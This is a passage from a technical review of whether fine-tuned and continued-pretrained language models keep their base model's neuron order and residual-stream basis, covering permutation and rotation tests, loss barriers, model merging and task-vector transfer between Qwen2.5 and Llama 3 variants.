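A high cosine similarity would be weak evidence of matching neurons if it also appeared between shuffled copies of a network. Wang tested this on one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose MLP has 8,960 neurons. Randomly reordering the base model's neurons changed the block's output only by rounding errors of about 0.00001, but it lowered the average cosine similarity between the block's MLP matrices and the instruct model's from about 1.000 to 0.002.

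This control shuffles every neuron. Shuffling only some of them lowers the similarity roughly in proportion, so shuffling a tenth would bring it down to about 0.9. All eight pairs are well above that.

Wang ran two similar controls on the attention matrices of one block in each of three models. The first reordered the heads. The second multiplied each gain of the normalisation layer by a random number between 0.5 and 2 and divided the corresponding weights in the next matrices by the same number. Neither changes the function the model computes. The table gives the cosine similarity between the base and instruct versions.

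| Model | Unchanged | Heads reordered | Channels rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9999 | 0.134 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9999 | 0.073 | 0.968 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9994 | 0.152 | 0.943 |

Shuffling the heads has a slightly weaker effect than shuffling the neurons, probably because there are so few heads. A random permutation leaves one item in place on average, which matters more among a dozen heads than among thousands of neurons.

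Rescaling hardly lowers the cosine similarity, but it increases the displacement 7 to 23 times. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the displacement of the attention matrices from 0.021 to 0.153, which is about the displacement that post-training produced in Llama-3.2-1B. A displacement of that size could therefore come from a change that does not affect the output. Rescaling is also a mild basis mismatch, since it leaves each channel in place but changes its units, and a cosine similarity of 0.99 does not rule out a small amount of rescaling.

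### Recovering a rotation from the embeddings

Matching neurons cannot reveal whether the residual stream has rotated. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, estimate that rotation from the token embeddings. Let E and E′ hold the embeddings of the tokens that two models have in common, with one row per token. The rotation or reflection that best maps one set onto the other is

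R = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2), with A = E′ᵀE

If the embeddings are identical, R is the identity matrix. Zhang and Goldstein use linear assignment to find the permutation closest to R, and they measure how closely the two agree. When the closest permutation is the identity, the agreement is the trace of R (the sum of its diagonal entries). Dividing the trace by the number of dimensions gives the average cosine of the rotation's angles, which is 1 for no rotation and close to 0 for a random one.

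Zhang and Goldstein expect related models to have an R near the identity because the gradient has no component along a symmetry's orbit. That argument doesn't strictly cover Adam or exclude a slow net rotation, but the method correctly classified every pair in LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated language models, and it can trace pruned models back to their originals. They also say that the transformations inside the attention layers are the identity for almost all real models, including all those in LeaFBench, though they give no angles with this claim.

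One of their experiments shows that the layers other than the embeddings hold the stream's basis in place. They replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B with zero-initialised embeddings for a different tokenizer, then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, the closest permutation paired 110 of the stream's 896 coordinates with the same coordinate in the original model. This rose to 828 after 3.3 billion tokens, and to all 896 from 4.8 billion tokens onwards. The new embeddings started with no trace of the old ones, so they must have learned the basis from the other layers, which still read from and wrote to the stream in the old coordinates.

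The closest permutation was therefore exactly the identity, but R itself was not close to it. The average cosine was only 0.36 at the end of training, or about 69 degrees if every direction rotates by the same angle. Zhang and Goldstein mention 0.4 as an example value for related models, but the average can be higher. They give a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for Qwen1.5-1.8B and a larger model that its developers built from it and trained further. Solving their formula, log p = log(n!) − t²/2, for the trace t gives an average cosine t/n of about 0.63, where n is the number of dimensions.

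These values probably overstate how far the stream has rotated. R gives equal weight to every direction, even those in which the embeddings barely vary. A small learned change in those directions can look like a large rotation. Random noise does not explain the overestimate, because it mostly averages out over the many tokens. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine fell only to 0.992, or about 7 degrees. For lightly post-trained models, the displacement gives a much tighter limit on a uniform rotation, about 0.9 degrees for Qwen2.5-7B.

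### Common ancestry and a common basis

Ancestry tests can also detect a relationship between models that have very little in common functionally. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small language models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed had clearly matching embeddings, while those with different seeds showed no significant match. Tong and colleagues report in *SeedPrints* that the random starting weights leave an identifiable mark that persists through pretraining and later adaptation.

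Yet when Frankle and colleagues and Neyshabur and colleagues trained image classifiers from identical random weights, the classifiers mostly had barriers between them. Both findings can hold because training may barely change some weights, such as the embeddings of rare tokens, so two models can keep many of the same random numbers while their neurons take on different roles. A fine-tuned model starts from trained weights, so a match with its checkpoint is better evidence that its neurons have kept their roles. Wang's similarities above 0.99 are stronger evidence than a p-value alone, because they show that nearly all of the trained weights' structure remains, not just enough to detect.

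## When heavy fine-tuning creates a loss barrier, is symmetry the cause?

The available tests suggest that reordered neurons don't cause the loss barriers found between some models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. In fine-tuned transformers, neuron matching has only ever paired each neuron with itself, and barriers tend to appear between models that learned different things. But these tests covered few models, and they checked for reordered neurons but not for rotations.

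### Three causes of a barrier

Symmetry could cause the barrier if fine-tuning reordered one model's neurons or rotated its internal directions. The models may also have learned different functions that are lost when their weights are averaged. Or they may have moved far apart in a curved loss landscape. Song and Zheng's bound on the barrier grows with the square of the distance between the models, so doubling the distance can quadruple the barrier even if every neuron keeps its role.

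A small model shows how different functions create a barrier without any symmetry. Let y = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, so that each hidden neuron reads its own input, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same value x in the training data. The target is x. Model A has a₁ = b₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, and model B has a₂ = b₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. Both are always right. Halfway between them all four weights are ½, and the output is

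x₁/4 + x₂/4 = x/2

If the mean square of x is 1, the barrier is ¼. Reordering the neurons can't remove it because each neuron is tied to its own input, and rescaling doesn't help either. The models' outputs differ only on new data, such as x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, where A outputs 3 and B outputs 1.

One can test whether symmetry is responsible by aligning the two models and measuring the barrier again. If the barrier disappears, symmetry was the cause. If it remains and the best matching leaves every neuron in place, reordered neurons are an unlikely explanation. If the matching moves neurons but the barrier remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a better matching. Alignment also doesn't show whether a remaining barrier comes from the models computing different functions or from curvature in the loss. Distinguishing these requires other evidence, such as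 how the models behave on unusual inputs and whether the barrier grows with the distance between them.

Matching neurons tests only for reordering, and transformers have other symmetries, as Theus and colleagues stress. Li and Shen's learned matching also covers rotations, but they applied it to independently trained models, not to models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint. For fine-tuned models, the size of the weight change provides some evidence about rotation. A uniform rotation of 60 degrees would weaken the signal between layers by 25% at the midpoint, which could well cause a barrier, but it would also move each weight matrix by its full norm. Even the displacement Wang measured for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.156 times the weight norm, allows a uniform rotation of only about 9 degrees, which weakens the signal by 0.6%. Rotation is therefore an unlikely cause of a barrier unless fine-tuning has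 moved the weights much further than this.

### Text classifiers that learned different shortcuts

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known loss barriers between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. It compares 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, 100 on QQP (which asks whether two questions are duplicates) and 48 on CoLA. Within each group, the models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the starting values of the new output layer.

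The convexity gap between two models is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. On each task, the models fell into two clusters, with small gaps within each cluster and large gaps between the two. The smaller cluster had 12 models on MNLI and one on CoLA. The table compares the clusters' average scores on ordinary held-out examples and on examples of an unfamiliar kind. The scores are accuracy for MNLI, F1 for QQP and a correlation for CoLA.

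| Task | Ordinary examples, larger cluster | Ordinary examples, smaller cluster | Unfamiliar examples, larger cluster | Unfamiliar examples, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The result is clearest on MNLI, where the unfamiliar examples are pairs of sentences that use the same words but where one does not follow from the other, such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". Models in the smaller cluster nearly always got these wrong, apparently because they checked for shared words and ignored word order. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax, though they relied on other shortcuts. As with the small model above, the two kinds of solution agree on ordinary data but differ elsewhere.

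The link is weaker on QQP. The two clusters differ more on ordinary examples than on unfamiliar ones, relative to the spread within a cluster, so one cluster may just contain slightly better models. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI had barriers about as large as BERT's but no clear clusters, so a barrier doesn't always separate two recognisable strategies.

More training did not bring the clusters together. On QQP, models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster moved further into their own. On MNLI, however, a curved path of nearly constant loss connected a model in one cluster to a model in the other, so the barrier between them lies only on the straight line.

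The start of fine-tuning seems to matter. When Juneja and colleagues trained the new output layer alone before training the whole model, the gaps shrank greatly and the clear clusters disappeared. This is probably because a random output layer produces different gradients in each run, which push the copies in different directions from the first step.

Distance between the weights is hard to rule out as a contributing cause. It separated the clusters about as well as the convexity gap did, and models that learn different functions also tend to end up further apart. But the relationship between distance and barrier was different within clusters than between them, which suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation.

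Juneja and colleagues report a direct test for symmetry in a footnote. They applied the methods of *Git Re-Basin* to the neurons within each attention head and found that the models were already aligned, with no permutation needed. They acknowledge that a better permutation might exist. They mention only neurons inside heads, so the test doesn't settle whether any MLP neurons had moved.

### Copies that differ by a tiny perturbation

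Two ordinary fine-tuning runs differ at every step because they process the data in different orders. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this source of variation. They trained a network partway, copied it, added a small perturbation to one copy's weights, and then trained both copies on the same examples in the same order. Without the perturbation, the two copies would stay exactly identical. Any loss barrier between the trained copies therefore comes from how training amplifies that one change.

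The size of each perturbation is given relative to the size of the network's weights at random initialisation. Its direction was either random or that of a single training step. For a ResNet-20 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training led to a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. The same perturbation had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and halfway through training only a perturbation of 10% still produced a barrier.

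Pretrained networks were far more stable, and their copies could move well apart with little or no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. With perturbations between 0.001% and 1%, the barrier was zero to two decimal places, although the copies ended up 38 to 40 units apart, almost regardless of the perturbation's size. Fine-tuning in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, separated the copies by 64 to 71 units with a barrier of at most 0.01.

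More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models, on five text tasks, starting from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). It also gave the most accurate models, with 91% on QNLI compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint, so the barriers were not a sign of failed training. OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion weights, showed the same tendency when fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its checkpoints from 1.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining were less stable than the one from 4 billion tokens.

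Similarly, a ViT-Base that had received extra training on ImageNet before the experiment developed barriers about ten times as large as one that had not. Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining fits a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result is also an average of only two runs. Qin and colleagues had found that barriers disappeared early in RoBERTa's pretraining and did not return, so longer pretraining probably does not always increase barriers.

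### Alignment did not remove the barriers

Kwok and colleagues also aligned their networks, mainly testing the ResNet-20s trained from scratch, which shared their random starting weights apart from the perturbation. Weight matching did not lower the barriers between them. It found some reordered neurons, slightly more when the barrier was high, but undoing the reordering did not reduce the barrier. The same algorithm does reduce barriers between ResNets with different random starts, so it isn't simply too weak for this architecture. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions, though a better search might still find a permutation that helps.

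A ResNet trained from scratch is a poor proxy for a fine-tuned language model. In a more relevant test, reported in an appendix, weight matching found only the identity permutation for the fine-tuned ViT and BERT models. The identity leaves the weights unchanged, so matching has no effect on any barrier between those models. This agrees with Juneja and colleagues' footnote. Kwok and colleagues don't report a matching for OLMo, so the evidence on larger decoder-only models is missing.

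The CKA comparison of activations doesn't depend on finding the right matching, because a symmetry alone cannot lower the score. For BERT fine-tuned on QNLI and MRPC, pairs with higher barriers had less similar activations in their last block, so these models did process inputs differently.

Distance explained the barriers in some experiments but not in others. In the ResNets trained from scratch, barriers rose steadily with the distance between the copies. In BERT, barriers and distance were nearly unrelated on some tasks, including QNLI, while OLMo's results were closer to those of the ResNets. Curvature may therefore account for part of the barrier in some models, but it has to be measured directly rather than inferred from distance.

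### Longer fine-tuning

If neurons slowly traded places during fine-tuning, models should become harder to average the longer they train. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of eight image tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps, then merged the eight models at each length. The table gives the merged model's average accuracy at the best length and at 2,048 steps, for full fine-tuning and for LoRA. TIES is a merging method that drops the smallest weight changes and, where the remaining changes to a weight differ in sign across models, keeps only those with the dominant sign.

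| Merging method | Full fine-tuning, best length | Full fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | LoRA, best length | LoRA, 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9% (2,048 steps) | 65.9% | 65.4% (128 steps) | 60.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256 steps) | 69.8% | 67.0% (128 steps) | 61.1% |
| TIES | 75.8% (256 steps) | 73.8% | 66.9% (128 steps) | 50.7% |

Under full fine-tuning, plain averaging was the only method that did not get worse with longer training, and the same was true of T5 models fine-tuned on seven text tasks. This is evidence against a basis mismatch that grows with training, because such a mismatch should also harm a plain average. But the average keeps only an eighth of each model's weight change, so a small mismatch could go unnoticed.

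Horoi and colleagues blame memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for more than half of the loss. To measure memorisation, they trained many models with and without particular examples and compared the models' confidence in the right answer. The difference in confidence grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for hard examples, but never exceeded 0.01 for easy ones. Merging destroyed mainly what the models had learned late in training. More than half of the examples that the separate models got right but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%. Weight changes from different tasks also conflicted more as training went on. But leaving out the hardest examples made the merged models worse, so some of this memorisation is useful.

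In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) asked the same question about newer language models. They used rank-16 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. For each model, they found the training length with the lowest validation loss, then continued training to five times that length.

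The average barrier between pairs of models rose steadily but stayed below 0.35 even at the longest training length. A loss increase of 0.35 raises perplexity by 42%, but unaligned, independently trained language models have much higher barriers, of 4 to 8. Simple averaging nevertheless lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. In mathematics, the merged 4-billion-parameter model fell from 64.8% to 20.3%. TIES improved over the same range of training lengths, from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7% at three times the optimal length.

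Both studies found that long training harms a plain average of LoRA models, but they disagree about TIES. Horoi and colleagues found that long training hurt TIES most under LoRA, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues found that it helped. Kozodoi and colleagues point to their higher rank, larger models and constant learning rate to explain the difference. They hypothesize that TIES filters out the noise from overtraining, but they haven't tested full fine-tuning.

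A LoRA adapter's rank limits how many neurons it can reorder. Reordering a layer's neurons with a permutation matrix P changes the weights from W to WP, a difference of W(P − I), where I is the identity matrix. Swapping one pair of neurons gives a difference of rank 1, and each further pair adds 1 to the rank if the neurons' weights are linearly independent. An adapter of rank 16 can therefore swap at most 16 pairs, or 32 neurons out of thousands. It also can't apply a rotation R that turns every direction in the residual stream, because R − I then has full rank. The barriers in Kozodoi and colleagues' models must therefore come almost entirely from something other than reordering or rotation.

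A mismatch between LoRA adapters could still have affected their merged models. An adapter's two thin matrices can change basis without changing their product, and Horoi and colleagues warn against averaging the matrices separately instead of averaging their products. The Qwen models are described as merged by simple averaging, which could mean either procedure. If the matrices were averaged separately, part of the lost accuracy could be a side effect of how the adapters were combined.

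### Larger and noisier steps

Heavy fine-tuning can also mean large steps. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (2025), Zhang, Theus and colleagues combined several training settings into one measure of noise,

S = η / (B(1 − μ))

where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples per step and μ the momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. They trained pairs of image classifiers from a shared checkpoint and compared the accuracy of each pair's average with that of the separate networks. The gain from averaging first rose with S, then fell. With a learning rate of 0.01, averaging added about 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100. With 0.2, it added 1.2 points, although the separate networks were about equally accurate. Still larger rates made merging fail.

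The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. For a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite images, the gain from averaging rose almost in proportion to the learning rate, up to 0.0001, the highest rate at which training still succeeded. But the separate models were much worse at that rate, so the best average came from models trained at 0.00003. When Zhang and colleagues merged models fine-tuned on two different image tasks, 0.00003 was again the best rate, and models trained at 0.0001 combined worst with the others.

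At a learning rate of 0.0001, Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between CLIP models, but Zhang and colleagues still saw a gain from averaging two models trained on the same task. So there is no universal learning rate above which barriers appear. Other training settings are also hard to use as a guide, because Kwok and colleagues report in their main text that larger batches make training more stable, but in an appendix that larger batches raise barriers.

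More noise also made the activations of two sibling models less alike, as measured by CKA, while the average of the two models improved. Models can evidently learn somewhat different features and still combine well. Zhang and colleagues used neuron matching only on independently trained networks, where a higher learning rate made alignment easier, so their work does not show why merging fails at very high learning rates.

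### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding good answers, and it can greatly change the model's abilities without moving its weights very much. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained directly from its base model for over 8,000 steps, 86% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

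"Unchanged" here means equal to within 0.00001 in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. A change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value can disappear in rounding, so many of these weights may have moved slightly during training. This hardly matters for the question of basis, because swapping two neurons would change nearly all of their weights by large amounts. If 86% of a layer's weights are unchanged, at most about 14% of its neurons can have been swapped, and only if the swaps account for every changed weight.

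This argument doesn't apply to rotations confined to a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weight changes from reinforcement learning had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they aren't confined to a few directions. They attribute the small number of changed weights mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. Measures meant to keep the model near its starting point, such as a penalty for changing its predictions, had little influence.

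In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B on mathematics with several methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. When the model generated its own answers during training, GRPO changed the weights about a tenth as much as supervised fine-tuning did (0.30 compared with 2.84), and in an almost perpendicular direction.

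Fine-tuned models can move in very different directions without a loss barrier between them. The weight changes of two supervised runs with different seeds had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate, yet the loss halfway between the runs was only 0.004 higher. The similarity is low because LoRA's random starting values determine which inputs each adapter responds to. Nikolich and colleagues suggest that GRPO with self-generated answers leaves the basin of the supervised models, but their evidence is the direction of the weight change, not the loss along the line between the models.

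They do report a sharp barrier between an adapter trained on rewarded answers and one trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The losses they give along this line rise from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64, but 8.64 is the DPO model's own loss, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean there is a barrier in the middle. The DPO model had a high loss because the test measured how likely it was to give the final answer immediately, and it usually wrote out a long solution first. But its accuracy on the GSM8K math problems was 93.5%, the highest of the methods they first compared.

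## Does continued pretraining bring basis mismatch back?

Continued pretraining can move a model's weights many times further than post-training does. Available measurements suggest that most neurons still keep their order, but the measurements don't rule out a partial rotation of the residual stream.

The strongest evidence of a mismatch comes from two specialised branches of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, describe training the Coder models on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, started from the Qwen2.5 base models and trained them on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text. Wang compared four of these models with their bases. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B has a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with its base, but the specialised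 models score far lower:

| Model | Cosine similarity with its base | Displacement as reported | Displacement implied by the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1.5B | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.77 |
| Coder 3B | 0.752 | 0.305 | 0.70 |
| Coder 7B | 0.637 | 0.831 | 0.85 |
| Math 1.5B | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.97 |

Wang describes the Coder models as independently trained in the abstract, but writes in the body that they start from the Qwen2.5 base. The cosines are consistent with the body, since they would be close to zero for unrelated models.

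The reported displacements are inconsistent. If two matrices have equal norms and a cosine similarity of c, their relative displacement is √(2(1 − c)), as computed in the last column. Only the reported figure for Coder 7B matches, and the other three are about half the computed values. Those three would fit a measure that divides the distance by the sum of the two norms instead of the base's norm alone. Wang's tests with reordered heads and rescaled channels use such a measure. For Qwen2.5-7B with its heads reordered, for example, the cosine of 0.0727 implies a displacement of 1.362, and Wang reports half that, 0.681.

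The table therefore seems to mix two scales, and the true displacements are probably between 0.6 and 0.9. The displacements of 0.021 and 0.153 in the rescaling test on Llama-3.1-8B would double as well. Displacements as large as 0.6 to 0.9 no longer help rule out reordering. From 0.71 upwards, the limit that was useful for instruct models allows every neuron to match another.

Wang also measured how the loss on WikiText-2 changes as weights move from each variant's values to its base's. One test moves a single transformer block, and the other moves all blocks together. The loss is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the perplexity by about 2.7.

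| Variant | Largest rise when one block moves | Largest rise when all blocks move |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |

A rise of 6.73 nats multiplies perplexity by more than 800. Three other instruct models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, showed almost no rise in either test. Wang concludes that continued pretraining takes a model entirely out of its base's low-loss neighbourhood.

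### The far end is probably a hybrid

These figures are not loss barriers in the usual sense, because, as Wang describes the test, only the transformer blocks change along the path. The token embeddings, the final normalisation layer and the output layer lie outside the blocks, so they presumably keep the variant's values throughout. The path from Coder would then end at a hybrid of the base's blocks and Coder's other layers, rather than at the base model.

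The results for Llama-3.2-1B support this reading. Its loss rises from 3.22 nats (perplexity 25) at the instruct version to 5.91 nats (perplexity about 370) at what Wang labels the base. A working base model should not do that badly on Wikipedia text. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a perplexity of 9.40 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model is larger, but size alone is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference in perplexity.

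Llama-3.2-1B also shows that the test can produce a large rise even when the neurons have not been reordered. The cosine similarity between its two versions is at least 0.99 in every block. Almost all of the rise comes from the last block, which feeds directly into the final normalisation and output layers.

Wang also subtracts only the variant's own loss, whereas a loss barrier is measured relative to the interpolated loss of both endpoints. If the other endpoint is a broken hybrid, most of the rise may reflect that endpoint's high loss.

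Interpolating only some of a model's weights can exaggerate the barrier, as a model with two weights shows. Let y = ewx, where e stands for the embeddings and w for the blocks. The base has e = 1 and w = 1, and the variant has e = 3 and w = ⅓, so both compute x. If e stays at 3 while w moves to the base's value, the output ends at 3x. If x has a mean square of 1, the squared-error loss rises from 0 to 4. If both weights move together, the output never exceeds 4x/3 and the barrier is only 1/9. Moving w alone makes the barrier 36 times as high, even though this model has no neurons to reorder.

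The problem could be worse than usual in the Qwen models. Hui and colleagues note that the smaller Coder models use the same matrix for embeddings and output. A hybrid of Coder 1.5B would therefore be mismatched at both its input and its output. The rotation speeds of the rotary position embeddings are also a setting rather than a weight, so if the base and variant use different speeds, the base's blocks would run with the wrong ones.

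The single-block results are more useful as a transplant test. In both Coder and Math, the loss rises most when the base's block replaces the first block, which reads the variant's embeddings directly. But 18 of Math's 28 blocks can each be swapped for the base's block without raising the loss by more than 0.1 nats, even though Math has the lowest cosine similarity of the four specialised models. This suggests that the base's blocks can still read from and write to Math's residual stream.

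Two things weaken that evidence. Language models can often lose a single middle block without much damage, and Math may predict Wikipedia text so poorly that a block from the base offsets some of the harm. Cosine similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether blocks are interchangeable, since Coder is closer to its base by that measure than Math is, yet 27 of its 28 blocks exceed 0.1 nats.

A proper test would interpolate every weight, including the embeddings and normalisation gains, and measure the loss of both intact models.

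### What a cosine of 0.6 allows

The specialised models scored 0.53 to 0.75, while the shuffled Qwen2.5-1.5B block scored 0.002, so a large share of the specialised models' neurons must have kept their positions.

The averages overstate the similarity somewhat, because Wang gives each small vector of normalisation gains the same weight as a matrix with millions of entries. If the two gain vectors in each block of Math 1.5B had not changed, the seven large matrices alongside them would have an average similarity of about 0.39.

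Even when the cosine between a neuron's old and new weights is only 0.39, a matching algorithm should pair the neuron with itself. Each MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 input weights, and each layer has 8,960 neurons. Unrelated random vectors of that length typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, and the highest among 8,960 of them is about 0.1. The neuron's new weights are therefore much closer to its old ones than to those of an unrelated neuron.

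This is an inference from averages, since Wang reports no matching for the Coder or Math models. Trained neurons resemble each other more than random vectors do. An average of 0.39 could also arise if 39% of the neurons had stayed unchanged and the rest had been reordered. That is unlikely, because training changes nearly every weight, but a minority of neurons could well have changed places. The best direct evidence is that Zhu and colleagues could still detect Llama 2's neuron order in Llemma after 750 billion more tokens of training.

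A rotation is harder to exclude. If every direction in the residual stream turned by an angle φ and nothing else changed, the cosine similarity of each large matrix would fall to cos φ. The reported averages would then correspond to rotations of 41 to 58 degrees. The actual rotation must be smaller, because training on trillions of tokens surely changed much else. Cosine similarity cannot separate a rotation from those other changes, but fitting a rotation to the two models' weights or activations could.

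Zhang and Goldstein's experiment with new embeddings gives some reason to expect the orientation to hold, because the other layers kept the stream's coordinates in place. Continued pretraining may work similarly throughout the network, because each layer changes gradually while its neighbours are still fitted to the old coordinates.

### Old updates on a new base

One can also test whether the old and new base models share a basis by fine-tuning the old one and adding the resulting task vector to the new one. This should help only if weights in the same position still have the same function.

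*Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tested this by continuing to pretrain RoBERTa-base on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, with 12,500 steps of 2,048 examples at each stage. When updates learned on the original RoBERTa were applied to the new model, their scores dropped quickly at the start of the biomedical training, then levelled off well above the new model's score without any update. This was true of full fine-tuning and of adapters, on both MNLI and ChemProt, a test about interactions between chemicals and proteins.

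Their interpolation test is more demanding than the comparison with a model that had no task training. They fine-tuned the original and the continued model on ChemProt, then measured performance at 25 points on the line between their weights. Performance dropped slightly in the middle, by about the same amount whether the biomedical training had lasted 2,500 or 12,500 steps. When they replaced the continued model with a RoBERTa pretrained from scratch, the drop was large. The architecture and task were the same, so the shared checkpoint probably explains the difference.

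They also plotted the attention patterns of individual heads. Heads at the same position in the original and continued models had similar patterns, as one would expect if the heads had kept their order. These were selected examples, not a measurement over all heads.

### Updates between separately pretrained models

In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) tried to move task vectors between two CLIP models pretrained separately on different image collections. Their method, TransFusion, first matches the attention heads, using singular values that don't depend on the order of the units inside a head. It then matches the units within each pair of heads, along with the MLP neurons and the coordinates of the residual stream. The table shows how each version of the task vector changed the new model's accuracy, in percentage points.

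| Task | New model alone | Task vector as it is | After Git Re-Basin | After TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +0.95 | +4.95 |
| DTD (textures) | 47.50% | −0.15 | −0.91 | +0.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +0.76 | +1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +0.79 | +3.64 |

Without alignment, the task vectors lowered accuracy on every task. Those for satellite images and house numbers also lowered the new model's accuracy by about 16 points on ImageNet-R, a separate set of images that tests its general ability. After alignment with TransFusion, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by less than half a point. The results for CLIP's text encoder were similar. On QQP, the unaligned task vector lowered accuracy by 8.29 points, and the aligned one raised it by 6.50.

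Even the aligned updates transferred little of the skill. The original fine-tuned models were more than 95% accurate on every image task except DTD, so a gain of 4.95 points on satellite images is roughly a tenth of the gain the update produced on its own base. One likely reason is that TransFusion only reorders units, while separately trained transformers usually also need their residual streams rotated. The two models may also have learned different features.

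### Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Updates transfer far more successfully between Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. This is evidence about continued pretraining only if one model was trained starting from the other's weights, and neither study of these transfers says whether 3.1 continues from 3.0. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes 3.1 only as an updated base model.

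Their measurements answer this indirectly. They computed the task vector from base to instruct model for both versions and found the two notably similar. They attribute this to shared post-training data, but shared data alone cannot explain it. If the two base models had their neurons in unrelated orders, similar changes would fall on different weights, and the cosine similarity would be close to zero. So the two versions very probably share a trained ancestor. Whether 3.1 continued from the finished 3.0 or branched off from an earlier checkpoint is unknown.

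*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) transferred the instruct update in both directions. MATH tests competition mathematics, GPQA tests advanced science and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 8B | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 8B with the update from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 76.6 |
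| Llama 3.0 8B Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the update from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 80.5 |

The MATH column is the most informative because the two instruct models differ most there. Llama 3.1 with the older update scores 29.9, close to the 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct. Llama 3.0 with the newer update scores 44.7, much closer to Llama 3.1 Instruct than to Llama 3.0 Instruct. The math skill transfers with the update, so the update must be acting on the right neurons.

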